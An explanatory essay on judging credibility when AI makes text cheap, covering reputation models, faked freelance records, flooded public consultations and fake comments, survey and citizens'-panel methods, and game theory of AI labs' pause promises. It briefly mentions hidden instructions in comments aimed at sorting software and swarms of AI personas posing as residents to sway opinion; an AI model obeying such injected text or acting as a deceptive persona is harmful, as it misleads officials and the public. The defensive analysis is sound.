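A clean record is weaker evidence than it looks, because a hostile adviser may tell the truth to build trust. Suppose a council thinks a new adviser is equally likely to be honest or hostile, and that an honest adviser's reports always prove true. The new adviser's first five reports all prove true. If a hostile adviser would have told the truth half the time, the chance that this one is honest is now 97 percent. If a hostile adviser would have told the truth 95 percent of the time, the chance is only 56 percent.

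The council should therefore compare what the adviser could gain from lying now with what she could have gained before. The engineer in the first example would write a hundred honest reports when a lie was worth 30, then lie when it was worth 60. The council can also divide a large decision among several firms, so that no single report is worth lying about.

### How AI makes a reputation cheaper to lose

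Someone who can return under a new name after being caught lying loses only the time it takes to regain trust. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, describe a woman who invented an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend to win sympathy in an online support group. When the members found her out, she moved to another group, and then another. With a language model, one person could play many such characters at once.

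In Friedman and Resnick's model, people meet in random pairs, see the record attached to each other's current name, and can then either cooperate or exploit each other. If names are permanent, everyone can cooperate with newcomers from the start, because cheats can't escape their records. If new names are free, a cheat can come back as a newcomer, so established members have to treat all newcomers badly enough to deter this. Friedman and Resnick call this "paying dues". On eBay, for example, a seller might wait for a newcomer's cheque to clear but ship to an established buyer at once.

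They prove that no other equilibrium does much better in a large community where people occasionally make mistakes or a few are malicious. In their model, if a tenth of the members leave each period and newcomers replace them, dues use up only about 5 percent of the benefits of full cooperation. But everyone in the model sees every betrayal, and a betrayal brings little gain.

The dues are much higher in the engineer's case, where the council misses half of all lies. To deter a lie worth 30, it would have to distrust every new name for 11 periods. An honest newcomer would then lose about 69 percent of the value of immediate trust.

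AI also makes it cheaper to fake a record during the wait. Suppose a new account needs fifty small completed jobs before clients trust it with a large one, and cheating on the large one brings in $60. If each small job takes $5 worth of work, the record costs $250 and the fraud loses money. If AI does each job for $0.50, the record costs $25 and the fraud makes $35. Reviews from invented customers can cost even less.

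A fraudster can also produce many records and show only the best. Someone who runs 1,024 newsletters can have each make a different set of ten yes-or-no predictions, so that one is bound to get all ten right. Subscribers who don't know about the other 1,023 can mistake its perfect record for skill. A forecaster's record is weak evidence of skill unless readers can tell how many names the forecaster has used.

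The chance of exposure falls too, because readers have more to check. If the council can check 50 claims per period and starts receiving 1,000 instead of 100, the chance of exposing any one lie falls from 50 to 5 percent. The engineer will then tell any lie worth more than 4.5.

Even a claim that the council finds false may not expose a liar, since honest people also make mistakes. In *Using Privileged Information To Manipulate Markets*, Benabou and Laroque extended Sobel's model to advisers with imperfect information and found that opportunists could manipulate prices repeatedly "without ever being fully found out".

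Readers can recover much of the lost deterrence by sharing what they find. Suppose 20 councils receive the same false report and each has a 5 percent chance of exposing it. If they tell one another, they all learn of the lie when any one of them exposes it, and the chance of that is 64 percent. To be worth telling, the lie would then have to bring the engineer about 58 per council instead of 4.5. The councils should hear her side before they pass on an accusation, because a mistaken one would spread just as widely.

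### Advice that protects the adviser

Reputation can also distort the advice of people who have no wish to cheat. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational cheap talk*, analysed an expert who wants to look accurate to a client who will later learn the truth. Suppose the council thinks a bridge has an 80 percent chance of being sound, and the engineer's test gives the right answer 70 percent of the time. If the test indicates that the bridge is unsound, there is still a 63 percent chance that it is sound, so she is more likely to look competent if she says "sound".

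She would say "sound" whatever the test showed, so the council learns nothing from her. An honest report would have raised the council's estimate of the chance of a defect from 20 to 37 percent, which might well justify a second test. In this two-answer version of the model, she reports honestly only if the council's initial estimate is between 30 percent, her test's chance of error, and 70 percent, its accuracy.

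Ottaviani and Sørensen show that when possible findings fall on a continuous range, experts can almost never convey everything they know. In their main examples, experts lean towards what the client already expects. But if the client takes their stated beliefs at face value, experts who know how able they are may exaggerate instead.

The council can reduce the problem by asking to see the test result. It can also ask the engineer for the probability of a defect and later fine her in proportion to her squared error, counting a defect as 1 and a sound bridge as 0. Her expected fine is lowest if she reports her actual estimate, 37 percent, so she has reason to be honest as long as the fine matters more to her than looking clever.

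Other advisers worry about looking biased. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, gives the example of a Cold War analyst who favoured better relations with Cuba but didn't want to seem soft on communism. Suppose a policymaker thinks better relations have a 50 percent chance of being wise, and an unbiased analyst's information is right 80 percent of the time. A favourable report from an analyst he fully trusts raises his estimate to 80 percent. If he thinks there is an even chance that the analyst would recommend better relations whatever the facts, the same report raises it only to 60 percent.

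An unbiased analyst wants to protect her reputation so that the person she advises will listen to her next time. In Morris's model, a report favouring better relations makes her look more biased even if events prove her right. She may therefore advise against better relations even though she believes in them, and if future advice matters enough to her, her present advice conveys no information. A statement against a sender's apparent interest is usually strong evidence, but it is weaker if the sender may be making it to look impartial.

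Morris also finds that concern for reputation restrains biased advisers and that their reports help the policymaker recognise them, so the overall effect can be good or bad. Later work shows that reputation doesn't always distort advice in the same direction. Chen and Ishida (2014), in *Careerist Experts and Political Incorrectness*, found that unbiased experts sometimes deliberately take the "incorrect" side to protect their reputations. *Good Lies* argues that some misreporting can benefit the decision maker, because truthful advice may reveal less about which experts are biased.

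A receiver therefore can't correct for the distortion with a fixed adjustment. One alternative is to choose a panel of advisers by their track records and then collect their views anonymously. This lets advisers who have earned a place give unpopular opinions without having to answer for them personally. But anonymity also makes it harder to catch an adviser who lies.

### Whether employers turn to records

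If letters have become less informative, employers might rely more on past work. On Freelancer.com, workers' review scores became slightly better predictors of callbacks after the AI writing tool arrived, but Cui and colleagues found no such change for job offers. The site also uses the score to decide which applications employers see first, so the change in callbacks could have come from some employers no longer reading as far down the list.

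Siddiq and Zhang (2026) studied Upwork, a similar site, in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* and found that track records came to matter less. They followed 49,610 workers and 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. For each quarter, they used a statistical model to predict how many contracts a worker would get and estimated how much each part of the worker's profile contributed to that prediction. They then compared how these contributions changed after ChatGPT's release in jobs with different exposure to AI. The table compares the most exposed jobs, such as translation, with jobs with no exposure.

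| Part of the profile | What it includes | Relative change in importance |
|---|---|---|
| Self-presentation | Title, description, listed skills | −2.8% |
| Credentials | Education, employment, portfolio | −2.4% |
| Reputation | Past contracts, client feedback, ratings, badges | −2.9% |
| Price | Posted hourly rate | +1.1% |

Clients' ratings and feedback therefore lost about as much weight as workers' descriptions of themselves. The ease of producing text can't fully explain this, because a worker can't have a chatbot write a real client's rating. Siddiq and Zhang suggest that AI makes the work of strong and weak workers more alike, so clients choose more by price. For example, if the best worker's output is worth 100 and the worst's is worth 50, a good record can spare a client a loss of up to 50. If AI raises the worst to 80, the record can spare the client a loss of only 20.

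There are two reasons to treat the figures in the table with some caution. First, the four contributions add up to predicted demand, so their total had to fall when demand fell by about 7 percent in the most exposed jobs. Second, the text in a profile also reveals the worker's trade, so the model may attribute some of the lost demand for translation to the wording of translators' profiles and past contracts.

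In a more direct comparison, Siddiq and Zhang found that demand for workers with strong profiles fell by about 6 percent relative to demand for those with weak ones in the most exposed jobs, beyond any such change in unexposed jobs. In the last four quarters the figure was about 10 percent. Demand also shifted towards cheaper workers, though this was statistically clear only in those quarters. But a "strong profile" here combines self-presentation, credentials and reputation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of past ratings.

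The results from the two sites can both be right, because an employer may trust ratings more than letters and still care less than before about who does the job. Someone deciding which engineer to believe about a bridge is in a different position from someone buying a translation. Even if AI makes the engineers' reports equally polished, an honest engineer is still safer to rely on than a dishonest one.

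### Staking one's own standing on a newcomer

A person without a track record can borrow credibility from someone who has one. When Henry Oldenburg launched the *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society* in 1665, he selected and vouched for what it printed. According to an article from the technology publisher O'Reilly, appearing in the journal was therefore a signal in itself. Today, arXiv requires many first-time authors to get an endorsement from an established author before they can post a paper, though the endorser doesn't have to certify that the paper is correct.

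Vouching is informative if the person who vouches knows something about the newcomer and will suffer for a bad choice. Suppose a member gains 3 in goodwill by vouching for someone, and loses standing worth 30 if that person is caught cheating. If the community catches half of all cheats, she will vouch only for people she thinks have less than a 20 percent chance of being one. She would vouch for anyone if there were no penalty. If the penalty were 300, she would need to be more than 98 percent sure that a newcomer was honest, and few newcomers would find anyone to vouch for them.

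Members can also sell their support. If a member's future trust is worth 90 to her, and the community has an even chance of catching the cheat she vouches for, she expects to lose at most 45 by vouching, even if being caught would end all trust in her. A bribe of 50 is therefore enough to buy her support. The "gift authorships" that worry ICLR are a similar trade.

One corrupt member can do a lot of damage if newcomers can vouch for others immediately. If everyone may vouch for ten people, she can bring in 1,110 accounts in three rounds, and a single person with a chatbot could operate them all. A community can prevent this by letting people vouch only after they have built a record. It should also keep a list of who vouched for whom, so that it can trace a group of fake accounts back to the member who let them in.

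### People with no record and no friends

The main objection to relying on records and vouching is that they shut out newcomers and outsiders who have something true to say. O'Reilly warns of a world in which people read a paper only if its author is at Harvard, which would waste much of the benefit of papers being easier to produce. Cui and colleagues raise a similar concern about newcomers to online work. Vouching helps only people who know a member, and it may not help those with unwelcome news because, by Morris's logic, a member who supports an unpopular claim risks looking biased even if the claim is right.

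Friedman and Resnick propose making newcomers safer to trust with "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers, a precursor to personhood credentials that gives each person one certified name per community. Someone who cheats can't return under another certified name, so the community can treat certified newcomers well from the first day. In their model, this restores almost full cooperation. Unlike an entry fee, the identifiers don't exclude people with little money.

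These identifiers only address the worry that a newcomer is a past cheater using a new name. They don't show that the newcomer is competent, so a newcomer's best option is often to make a claim that readers can check, such as one with a formal proof.

A newcomer whose claims are hard to check can start with a small job. Siddiq and Zhang cite research by Pallais (2014) showing that an early reputation can increase later hiring in online markets. They also cite Kokkodis and Ransbotham (2023), who found that clients at first try cheaper workers with weaker reputations, then move to more reputable ones after bad results. So honest newcomers can lose work because of other newcomers' failures. A small job is also a better test of competence than of honesty, since someone planning a larger fraud would do the small job well.

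Readers can also set aside some time for unknown senders. Suppose assessing a stranger's message costs $1 of a reader's time, and one stranger in fifty turns out to be a reliable source worth $90 to the readers of a channel. Each assessment then brings an average of $1.80, more than it costs. But if ten readers share the benefit equally, the reader who makes the assessment gets only $0.18, so each will prefer to leave the job to someone else. Whoever runs the channel should therefore pay for these assessments, choose the messages at random and publish the results, so that a stranger who proves right starts to build a record.

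## Keeping a public consultation informative

Most people who comment on a proposed rule have no record with the agency and may never write to it again. Before AI, the agency could still learn from a comment's argument, for example that a new noise limit for lorries would rule out a common type of brake. It could also infer that someone cared enough about the rule to spend an evening writing. AI hasn't made the argument less useful, because whether the brakes exceed the limit doesn't depend on who or what wrote the comment. But the agency can no longer infer from a comment's arrival that anyone cared. Legislators have the same problem with letters from voters.

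### How much of the surge is due to AI

Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, define "agentic flooding" as an AI-enabled surge in requests that strains a government service. They searched 12 countries using language models, checked the results by hand, and found 84 probable cases in 11 jurisdictions. In 87 percent of them, people had used AI to write legally sophisticated text cheaply and had done everything else themselves. Requests became more complex in 90 percent of cases and more numerous in 60 percent. Some German social courts, for example, largely blame AI for a 55 percent rise in cases in 2025, and some of the letters they receive exceed 4,000 pages.

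Schmitz and colleagues included a case only if officials or another credible source had blamed AI for the surge, and they don't claim to show that AI caused it. In their charts of yearly volumes for 12 of the services, only some of the surges begin around ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and others were already under way.

Comments on US federal rules also multiplied long before ChatGPT. In *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, Marcum and Paine (2026) count an average of 46,000 published comments a year from 2000 to 2007, 279,000 from 2008 to 2015, and 1.52 million from 2016 to 2025. Part of the early growth came from agencies gradually moving to a shared website, Regulations.gov. The largest surge came in 2017, when the Federal Communications Commission received more than 20 million comments, through a separate system, on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all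 traffic alike. According to Free Press' *Pro-Democracy Groups and Leaders Urge Federal Agencies Not to Silence Public*, New York's attorney general later exposed a secret campaign, funded by the broadband industry, that had paid for millions of those comments.

### Comments from people who may not exist

False comments do the most harm where officials count supporters and opponents. Open Road Renewables wanted to build a solar farm in Morrow County, Ohio. Its vice president, Doug Herling, found at least 34 comments from people who had apparently given false names or falsely claimed to live in the county. All 34 opposed the project. For *Are faked public comments about to tank an Ohio solar farm?* (2026), Canary Media looked for the commenters in voter records and an online directory. It could match only one name to the stated town, and its email to that person bounced.

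Herling then removed the false, anonymous and duplicate comments. More than 78 percent of the remaining commenters supported the solar farm, but the figure was 58 percent within the county and 44 percent in the three townships where the company wanted to build. Herling works for the developer, and leaving out anonymous comments may have excluded some real opponents, so his count isn't neutral. The state's siting board refused the permit in March 2026. The board acknowledged the suspect comments but held that there was substantial opposition without them, Kowalski reports in *Ohio blocks big solar farm, despite apparently fake public comments*. It may have been right, because the local governments had also objected. But even the honest comments came from people who had chosen to write, so they couldn't show what most residents wanted.

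Nobody has shown that AI wrote the Ohio comments. The abuse also isn't confined to one side. In an earlier dispute over drilling under Ohio's state parks, someone allegedly attached more than 150 people's identities to pro-drilling comments without their permission, according to Kowalski's *'Falsified' public comments loom over Ohio state parks drilling decisions*.

New Mexico's attorney general examined all 17,419 comments on an air quality permit for Project Jupiter, a data centre for Oracle and OpenAI. About 60 percent were copies of one letter in favour, and most of those listed out-of-state phone numbers. About 4,700 comments, most of them against, came from just 17 internet addresses. Another 22, in the names of public officials and organisations, came from a single computer, and several of those officials said they hadn't written or approved them. Bowling (2026), in *New Mexico AG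 finds ‘substantial share’ of Project Jupiter public comments raise concerns*, quotes the attorney general's conclusion that a number of the comments "cannot be read as a measure of public opinion" until someone verifies them. The attorney general didn't accuse anyone in particular, and some of the patterns may have innocent explanations. For example, a campaign's website might forward thousands of real people's comments from one address.

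### The half million comments that never arrived

One widely reported American example of inflated public comment did not involve AI. In 2026 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) proposed giving political appointees more power over federal research grants. When the comment period closed in July, Regulations.gov showed almost 500,000 comments. *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* (Marcum and Haddad, 2026) gives the true number as about 164,000.

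The fault was in the comment form, which let anyone who attached a file of other people's comments enter how many people or organisations the file represented. The site then added that number, up to 999,999, to the total without checking it. *No, There Aren't 500,000 Comments on OMB's Proposed Reg* (2026) describes a test in which a single submission raised the total for a notice about public land from 310 comments to more than a million by the next day.

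The General Services Administration, which runs the site, removed the question from the form on 4 September 2026. Six days later it relabelled the total as the number of submissions received, including unpublished ones, but did not correct the old totals. Marcum and Haddad checked a random sample of 300 earlier proposals and found a few other strange figures. For example, the site shows 656,575 comments on a maintenance order for one model of Airbus but has published only four. They can't prove that anyone inflated that number, but they can't think of another explanation.

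The question also had an honest use, because an association could upload one letter with 10,000 signatures. A reader who replied to the July post had audited every file from 2005 to 2020 whose submitter claimed it contained more than 99 comments. He found no inflated numbers from established organisations, which had reputations to protect. He suggested letting registered organisations keep uploading comments in bulk, since otherwise they would send each member to the website separately. An agency could do this without the old confusion by publishing separate totals for submissions and for the signatures that organisations say they collected.

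### The people whom effort kept out

Making it hard to write to the government again would be a mistake. The effort that a letter used to take was evidence of concern, but people's ability to make that effort also depended on free time, education and confidence in dealing with officials. A retired lawyer with a mild objection could easily write a better letter than a night-shift worker whose street was going to flood. Schmitz and colleagues describe how AI can explain the rules, fill in the forms and spare people some of the stress of dealing with officials. They add that some governments tolerate these burdens, or even keep them on purpose, because the burdens keep the number of claims down. In most of the 84 cases, people used AI in good faith.

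A service can help more people even as its own figures make it look worse. Suppose 1,000 people have a valid complaint against an agency. When complaining is hard, 200 of them complain, along with 50 people whose complaints are groundless, so 80 percent of complaints are valid. When AI makes complaining easy, 800 of them complain, along with 800 people whose complaints are groundless. Only half of the complaints are now valid, and the agency has more than six times as many to read, but 600 more people have a chance of getting what they are owed.

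Something like this may be happening in the German courts. Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence that AI has improved claimants' chances of winning. But if those chances have stayed the same while cases rose by 55 percent, about 55 percent more people are winning.

Delay is the main argument for adding obstacles. *Drowning in slop* (Freedman, 2026) reports that claims against employers in Britain rose by 39 percent in the year to March 2026, and that tribunals are now listing some hearings for 2029. These delays harm mistreated workers as well as businesses. Governments can add obstacles quickly, as they did in 17 percent of the cases. Japan blocked some internet addresses from submitting comments, and Australia considered bringing back fees for requests for official documents. But fees and in-person appointments deter poorer and less confident people most, and Freedman warns that a panicked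 government may shut out those who most need help.

An agency can make each complaint quicker to handle, for instance with a form that asks which decision was wrong, when the agency made it and what evidence there is. Two people with the same complaint each need a decision, so the agency can't merge their cases. But if 300 people report the same error, the agency can correct it once for everyone affected, including people who never complained.

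### Step one: decide whether you want arguments or opinion

Before it opens a consultation, an agency should decide what it needs to find out, because different questions require different methods.

| What the agency needs | How to get it | Whose identity to check |
|---|---|---|
| Facts and arguments it has missed | Open comments, grouped by argument | Nobody's, unless the point depends on who is making it |
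| What the public thinks now | A survey of a random sample | The people in the sample |
| What the public would think after studying the issue | A randomly chosen citizens' panel | The panel's members |
| Whether it has wronged someone | A complaint form | The person complaining |

The Administrative Procedure Act generally requires US federal agencies to let interested people submit "written data, views, or arguments", and agencies must consider all the relevant ones, according to *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021) from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure. Courts also expect agencies to respond to significant comments. Marcum and Paine point out that the Act doesn't require agencies to consider how many comments they receive. An agency therefore has no greater duty when it receives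 ten thousand copies of a weak argument than when it receives one, but it needs to give a proper answer to even a single comment showing that a rule would ban a common brake.

Agencies are more likely to address a concern about fairness when more people raise it, according to *Chapter 5 Conclusion*, part of a study of campaigns to influence US rules. This may be reasonable, since some rules depend on values as well as facts. Free Press argues that agencies must not treat comments from the public at large like fraudulent ones. But an agency that wants to know how many people hold a view needs a better method than counting those who wrote in. Legislators need one even more, because they have good reason to care what voters want.

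If the agency wants arguments, it should ask specific questions. "Which vehicles could not meet this limit by 2028, and why?" will bring in more useful facts than "What do you think of this proposal?" ACUS encourages agencies to tell the public which kinds of comments would help most, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving the Management of Public Comments in a Digital Age* (2021).

### Step two: answer each argument once

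Suppose an agency receives 20,000 comments. Of these, 14,000 are copies of a letter that makes three arguments, and the other 6,000 make another 40 between them. The agency has 43 arguments to answer, however many people made each one. It can list the arguments with its replies and show which comments it placed under each. The US Environmental Protection Agency does something similar when it posts one representative letter in place of thousands of identical ones.

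Answering each argument once, however many times it is submitted, reduces the incentive to flood a consultation because repeating an argument achieves nothing. It also protects people who used a form letter or a chatbot, since their argument gets the same answer as anyone else's.

Text-matching software can find copies of a form letter, but AI can now write the same letter in 10,000 different ways. Staff should therefore group comments by what they claim, what evidence they offer and what change they want. The variety also makes it harder to tell a campaign from a spontaneous reaction. Tech Policy Press' *The Public Rejects OMB's Federal Financial Assistance Rule* analysed about 51,000 comments on the grant rule and found that 94 percent opposed it. Only about 16 percent were form letters, and the article concluded that the opposition was overwhelmingly grassroots. That may well be true,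 given how many scientists the rule would affect, but a low share of form letters is weaker evidence of independent authors than it was when people had to write each variation themselves.

AI can also generate many different arguments, including bad ones that take a long time to refute. Schmitz and colleagues note that limiting the number of submissions is unlikely to help when the problem is their complexity. The agency can ask for the main claims on the first two pages and treat the rest as an appendix. It should publish its list of arguments in draft before it decides, so that people can point out any it has missed or misunderstood.

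### Step three: measure opinion with a random sample

If everyone has the same chance of being chosen, a small survey can represent a large population. The margin of error, which covers 95 percent of samples, is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n),

where p is the share who hold an opinion and n is the number of people surveyed. For 1,000 people who are evenly divided, it is about 3 percentage points either way. It is almost the same for a city as for a whole country, because the size of the population hardly matters once it is much larger than the sample.

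More comments from volunteers don't necessarily bring the result closer to what the public thinks. Suppose 60 percent of a town's 100,000 adults support a new bypass and 40 percent oppose it.

| Who responds | Responses | Share opposed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of supporters and 5% of opponents | 2,600 | 77% |
| 10% of supporters and 50% of opponents | 26,000 | 77% |
| 1% of supporters, 5% of opponents and 10,000 invented supporters | 12,600 | 16% |
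| 4% of supporters and 5% of opponents | 4,400 | 45% |
| A random sample of 1,000 adults | 1,000 | Usually 37% to 43% |

In the second row, there are ten times as many comments, but they are just as misleading because opponents are still five times as likely to write. The fourth row shows how AI could make comments more representative by helping people who wouldn't otherwise have written. But a council that saw only the comments couldn't tell which row described its situation.

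The survey's 3-point margin covers only chance in who is selected, so the result may be further off if people who decline to answer have different opinions from those who agree. The council should report how many people it approached, contact them more than once and compare the respondents with census figures. It should choose people from a list of addresses and invite them by post, because anyone can have AI fill in an open online survey many times. If it also wants a separate figure for people living near the route, it needs more of them in the sample, because with only 100 the margin for that group would be about 10 points.

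The council also has to decide in advance whose opinion counts. In Ohio, the solar farm had majority support among all the commenters Herling kept, but not among those from the three townships. A good survey would have measured opinion in both groups accurately, but the board would still have had to decide how much weight to give each.

A survey can also measure how strongly people feel, which is something agencies used to learn from letters. The council could ask people to choose between the bypass and other uses of the same money, such as better buses or a lower tax bill. Asking "How important is this to you?" isn't enough, because people can answer "very" without giving anything up.

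### Step four: give a panel time to learn

Surveys work badly when most people haven't thought about the question. Someone who gets a phone call about where to bury nuclear waste may give an answer that would change after an hour's reading. For such questions, the government can choose a panel of citizens at random, have them study the issue together, and ask what they conclude.

The organizer might send invitations to 10,000 random addresses, get 400 acceptances, and draw 100 of those people so that the panel matches the population in age, sex, region, education and initial opinion. Paying members and covering their childcare makes it less likely that only people with free time accept. The panel hears from specialists and from both sides, questions them, discusses the issue in small groups and votes in secret.

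Ireland convened a Citizens' Assembly of 99 randomly chosen members and a chair. In 2017 the assembly recommended ending the near-ban on abortion in the country's constitution, and about two thirds of voters agreed in a referendum the following year. This shows that ordinary people can work through a difficult and divisive subject, though one success doesn't establish that such panels are generally a good guide to what voters will accept.

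A panel of 100 is too small to measure a close division of opinion, since its margin of error is about 10 points. It is useful mainly for showing the reasons members give and how their views change as they learn. Whoever writes the briefing or picks the specialists can influence the result, so opponents and supporters should both review the material, and the government should publish it. People can still use AI-written arguments to try to persuade the members, but they can't add themselves to the panel.

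### Step five: verify identity only where you count heads

If a comment points out that a proposed noise limit would ban a common brake, the agency can check this with a manufacturer without knowing who wrote the comment. If it required identification from everyone, it would lose comments from employees who fear their bosses and from people without documents. It does need to check identity when it reports how many residents signed a petition, or when a comment depends on personal experience, such as a farmer's account of a well that ran dry.

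The Regulatory Review lists reCAPTCHA, a test that websites use to keep out software, among the tools in ACUS's 2021 advice. Schmitz and colleagues report that such tests no longer reliably identify human visitors. ACUS is revisiting the subject through a project on processing comments. It announced the project in April 2026, according to Notice & Comment's *ACUS Update* (2026), and asked for the public's views in October.

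When the number of submissions matters, Schmitz and colleagues recommend digital identity systems that let an agency limit submissions per person. Personhood credentials could do this without revealing people's names. An agency that has neither can check a random sample by letter or phone. Suppose a legislator receives 10,000 letters about a bill and her staff try to reach 200 of the senders. If 130 confirm that they sent the letter, 40 deny it and the staff can't find the other 30, then between 20 and 35 percent of the sample is false. She should report the whole range, because the 30 could include both invented people and real people the staff couldn't reach.

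Agencies should also let people search for comments filed under their names and have false ones marked. A false comment distorts the count and also harms the person it names, because neighbours or employers may believe that person wrote it.

### Using AI to sort comments and mediate discussion

In a quarter of the cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected, governments responded by introducing AI tools of their own. For example, British planning authorities used one to analyse the sentiment of large numbers of comments. That is a poor use of open comments, because it measures the opinions of people who chose to comment. AI is better suited to grouping comments that make the same point in different words.

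The agency should ask for a complete list of arguments rather than a summary of the main themes. The most important comment may be the only one of its kind, like the one about the brakes, and a summary would probably leave it out. A random sample would probably miss it too, so staff should test the software by planting a few comments with unusual arguments. They should also check that the software doesn't follow instructions hidden in comments.

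Each argument on the list should link to the original comments, so that anyone can check whether the software described them fairly. The links would also help the agency defend itself. Former federal officials warn that courts may overturn actions that agencies took with the help of AI, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) reports concern that AI could make agencies' decisions harder to explain.

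AI can also help people find positions they share. In 2024, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind published tests in *Science* of an AI mediator they called the Habermas Machine. Members of a small group each wrote their opinion on a political question. One model drafted several statements that the group might support, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system showed the group the statement that did best under a voting rule, then revised it using the members' criticisms. Participants preferred its statements to a human mediator's 56 percent of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards.

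The human mediators were other participants with no professional training, so the result doesn't show that AI is better than an experienced facilitator. The system also didn't check facts, so a group could have agreed on something false. A citizens' panel could use such a tool to draft its recommendations after hearing the evidence, with members free to reject the draft and publish a dissent. Since 2024, governments have mostly kept to narrower tools. Schmitz and colleagues found that the vast majority of the tools in the cases they studied handled only one step of a process.

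### When AI personas influence the real public

Even a well-run consultation can't undo manipulation that happens before people respond. In a 2026 article in *Science*, Schroeder and co-authors warn that coordinated swarms of AI personas, with lasting identities and memory of past conversations, could join online communities and make a fringe opinion look common.

Suppose forty fake personas spend months in a town's parents' groups complaining about a plan to merge two schools. Real parents come to believe most of their neighbours are angry, and some of them write to the council. These parents would pass any identity check, because they are real people giving their own opinions. A random survey would accurately measure the change in opinion but would not reveal its cause.

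The article describes what such swarms could do but doesn't measure how much they would change opinions. The hidden chatbots in the eight-week experiment described earlier hardly changed anyone's mind, but a single chatbot can't make a view look popular the way a swarm can. The council can guard against this false impression by surveying residents when it first announces the plan, repeating the survey later and publishing both results. If only 20 percent of parents oppose the merger, the others can learn from the results that most parents don't share the anger they see in their online group.

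## Judging what laboratories, governments and researchers say about AI risk

When an AI company promises to hold back a dangerous model, there is nothing to test yet, and most of the later evidence will be inside the company. A thorough safety policy was once evidence that skilled people had spent weeks on the subject, but a language model can now draft one in minutes. Readers therefore have to judge the promise by the company's incentives, starting with what it would gain by breaking its word.

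### When a promise to pause is worth believing

In 1990 the game theorist Robert Aumann described a game in which both sides want to cooperate but can't believe each other's promises. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) explains the game and tests it. In an AI version, two laboratories each decide whether to pause or to race (keep building more powerful models as fast as they can). The table shows what one laboratory gets.

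| | The other pauses | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| It pauses | 9 | 0 |
| It races | 8 | 7 |

Both laboratories would most like to pause together. But pausing alone is so bad that a laboratory should pause only if it thinks the other is more than 87.5 percent likely to pause too.

Suppose the other laboratory says "we will pause". If it means to pause, it wants to be believed, because it gets 9 if its rival pauses and 0 if its rival races. If it means to race, it still wants to be believed, because it gets 8 if its rival pauses and 7 if its rival races. It will make the promise whichever it intends to do, so Aumann concluded that the promise conveys no information.

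With the 8 changed to 6, a laboratory that means to race gets 6 if its rival pauses and 7 if its rival races, so it has no reason to encourage a pause. Only a laboratory that means to pause will promise to, so its rival can believe the promise. Public anger could produce this change if people blamed a laboratory much more for racing alone than for racing alongside its rival. A penalty for breaking promises would also work. A false promise gains only 1 in Aumann's original game, so any penalty above 1 outweighs that gain. In *Promises and Endogenous Reneging Costs*, Heller and Sturrock (2018) model partners on a joint project for whom the penalty is their own dislike of breaking their word.

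People cooperate more in this game than Aumann's argument suggests. Charness had students in Barcelona play it for money, with Aumann's exact payoffs and two variations. One student in each pair sent the other a written message saying which move to expect, and then both chose. They reached the best outcome 86 percent of the time, compared with 13 to 21 percent when nobody could send a message. The economists Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin had expected something like this. A sender who thinks the other side will believe the promise does best by keeping it, since keeping it earns 9 and breaking it earns 8.

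The results were closer to Aumann's prediction when senders had to choose their move before writing the message. Schlag and Vida (2015) also treat talk about future plans and talk about past actions as separate problems. A laboratory's promise to pause therefore deserves more belief if made before the laboratory decides on its next training run than if made afterwards.

Charness also describes a less encouraging experiment by Clark and colleagues, in which a player who broke a promise gained more from the other's trust. After both players had promised to cooperate, they did so only half the time, compared with 96 percent of the time in a similar game where a promise-breaker gained nothing from being trusted.

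In a prisoner's dilemma, promises hardly help. Charness tested a version in which, on the same scale, racing against a pauser brings 12 and pausing alone brings 1, so racing is better whatever the other side does. Of the students who sent messages, 79 percent promised to cooperate, but only 12 percent of those who promised kept their word. Even if its rival were certain to pause, a laboratory would keep its promise only if the penalty for breaking it were more than 3.

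Repeated dealings may help. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, had small language models play ten rounds of four such games, including the prisoner's dilemma. When the models could exchange non-binding messages, the share of rounds in which both cooperated rose by 26 to 30 percentage points. But these models were far less capable than current ones and had nothing real at stake.

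Whether the AI race resembles a prisoner's dilemma depends largely on how dangerous the participants think racing is, so two laboratories could disagree about which game they are playing. Suppose a joint pause would give each laboratory a payoff of 9, while racing alone would give it 12 if all went well and nothing if it caused a catastrophe. A laboratory that puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent values racing alone at 10.8, which is more than it would get from the pause, so it faces a prisoner's dilemma. A laboratory that puts the chance at 30 percent values racing alone at only 8.4, so it would rather pause if the other did.

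The more rivals a laboratory has, the surer it needs to be of each one. If it has five rivals and gets nothing from pausing when any of them races, it needs to be about 97 percent sure of each to reach the 87.5 percent threshold. One untrustworthy company can therefore prevent a pause that the others want.

### A promise that Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic once promised to pause AI development even if its rivals did not. The first version of its safety policy, published in 2023, committed it to stop developing and deploying models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this commitment with public goals that it describes as nonbinding.

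Anthropic (2026) explained that some safeguards for more advanced models might be impossible without collective action, that governments had moved slowly, and that tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic had promised to accept the game's payoff of 0 and was no longer willing to.

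The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider any laboratory's safety commitments worthless. Anthropic did announce the change openly and give reasons that fit the theory. But outsiders can place little reliance on a promise that a company can rewrite when it becomes hard to keep.

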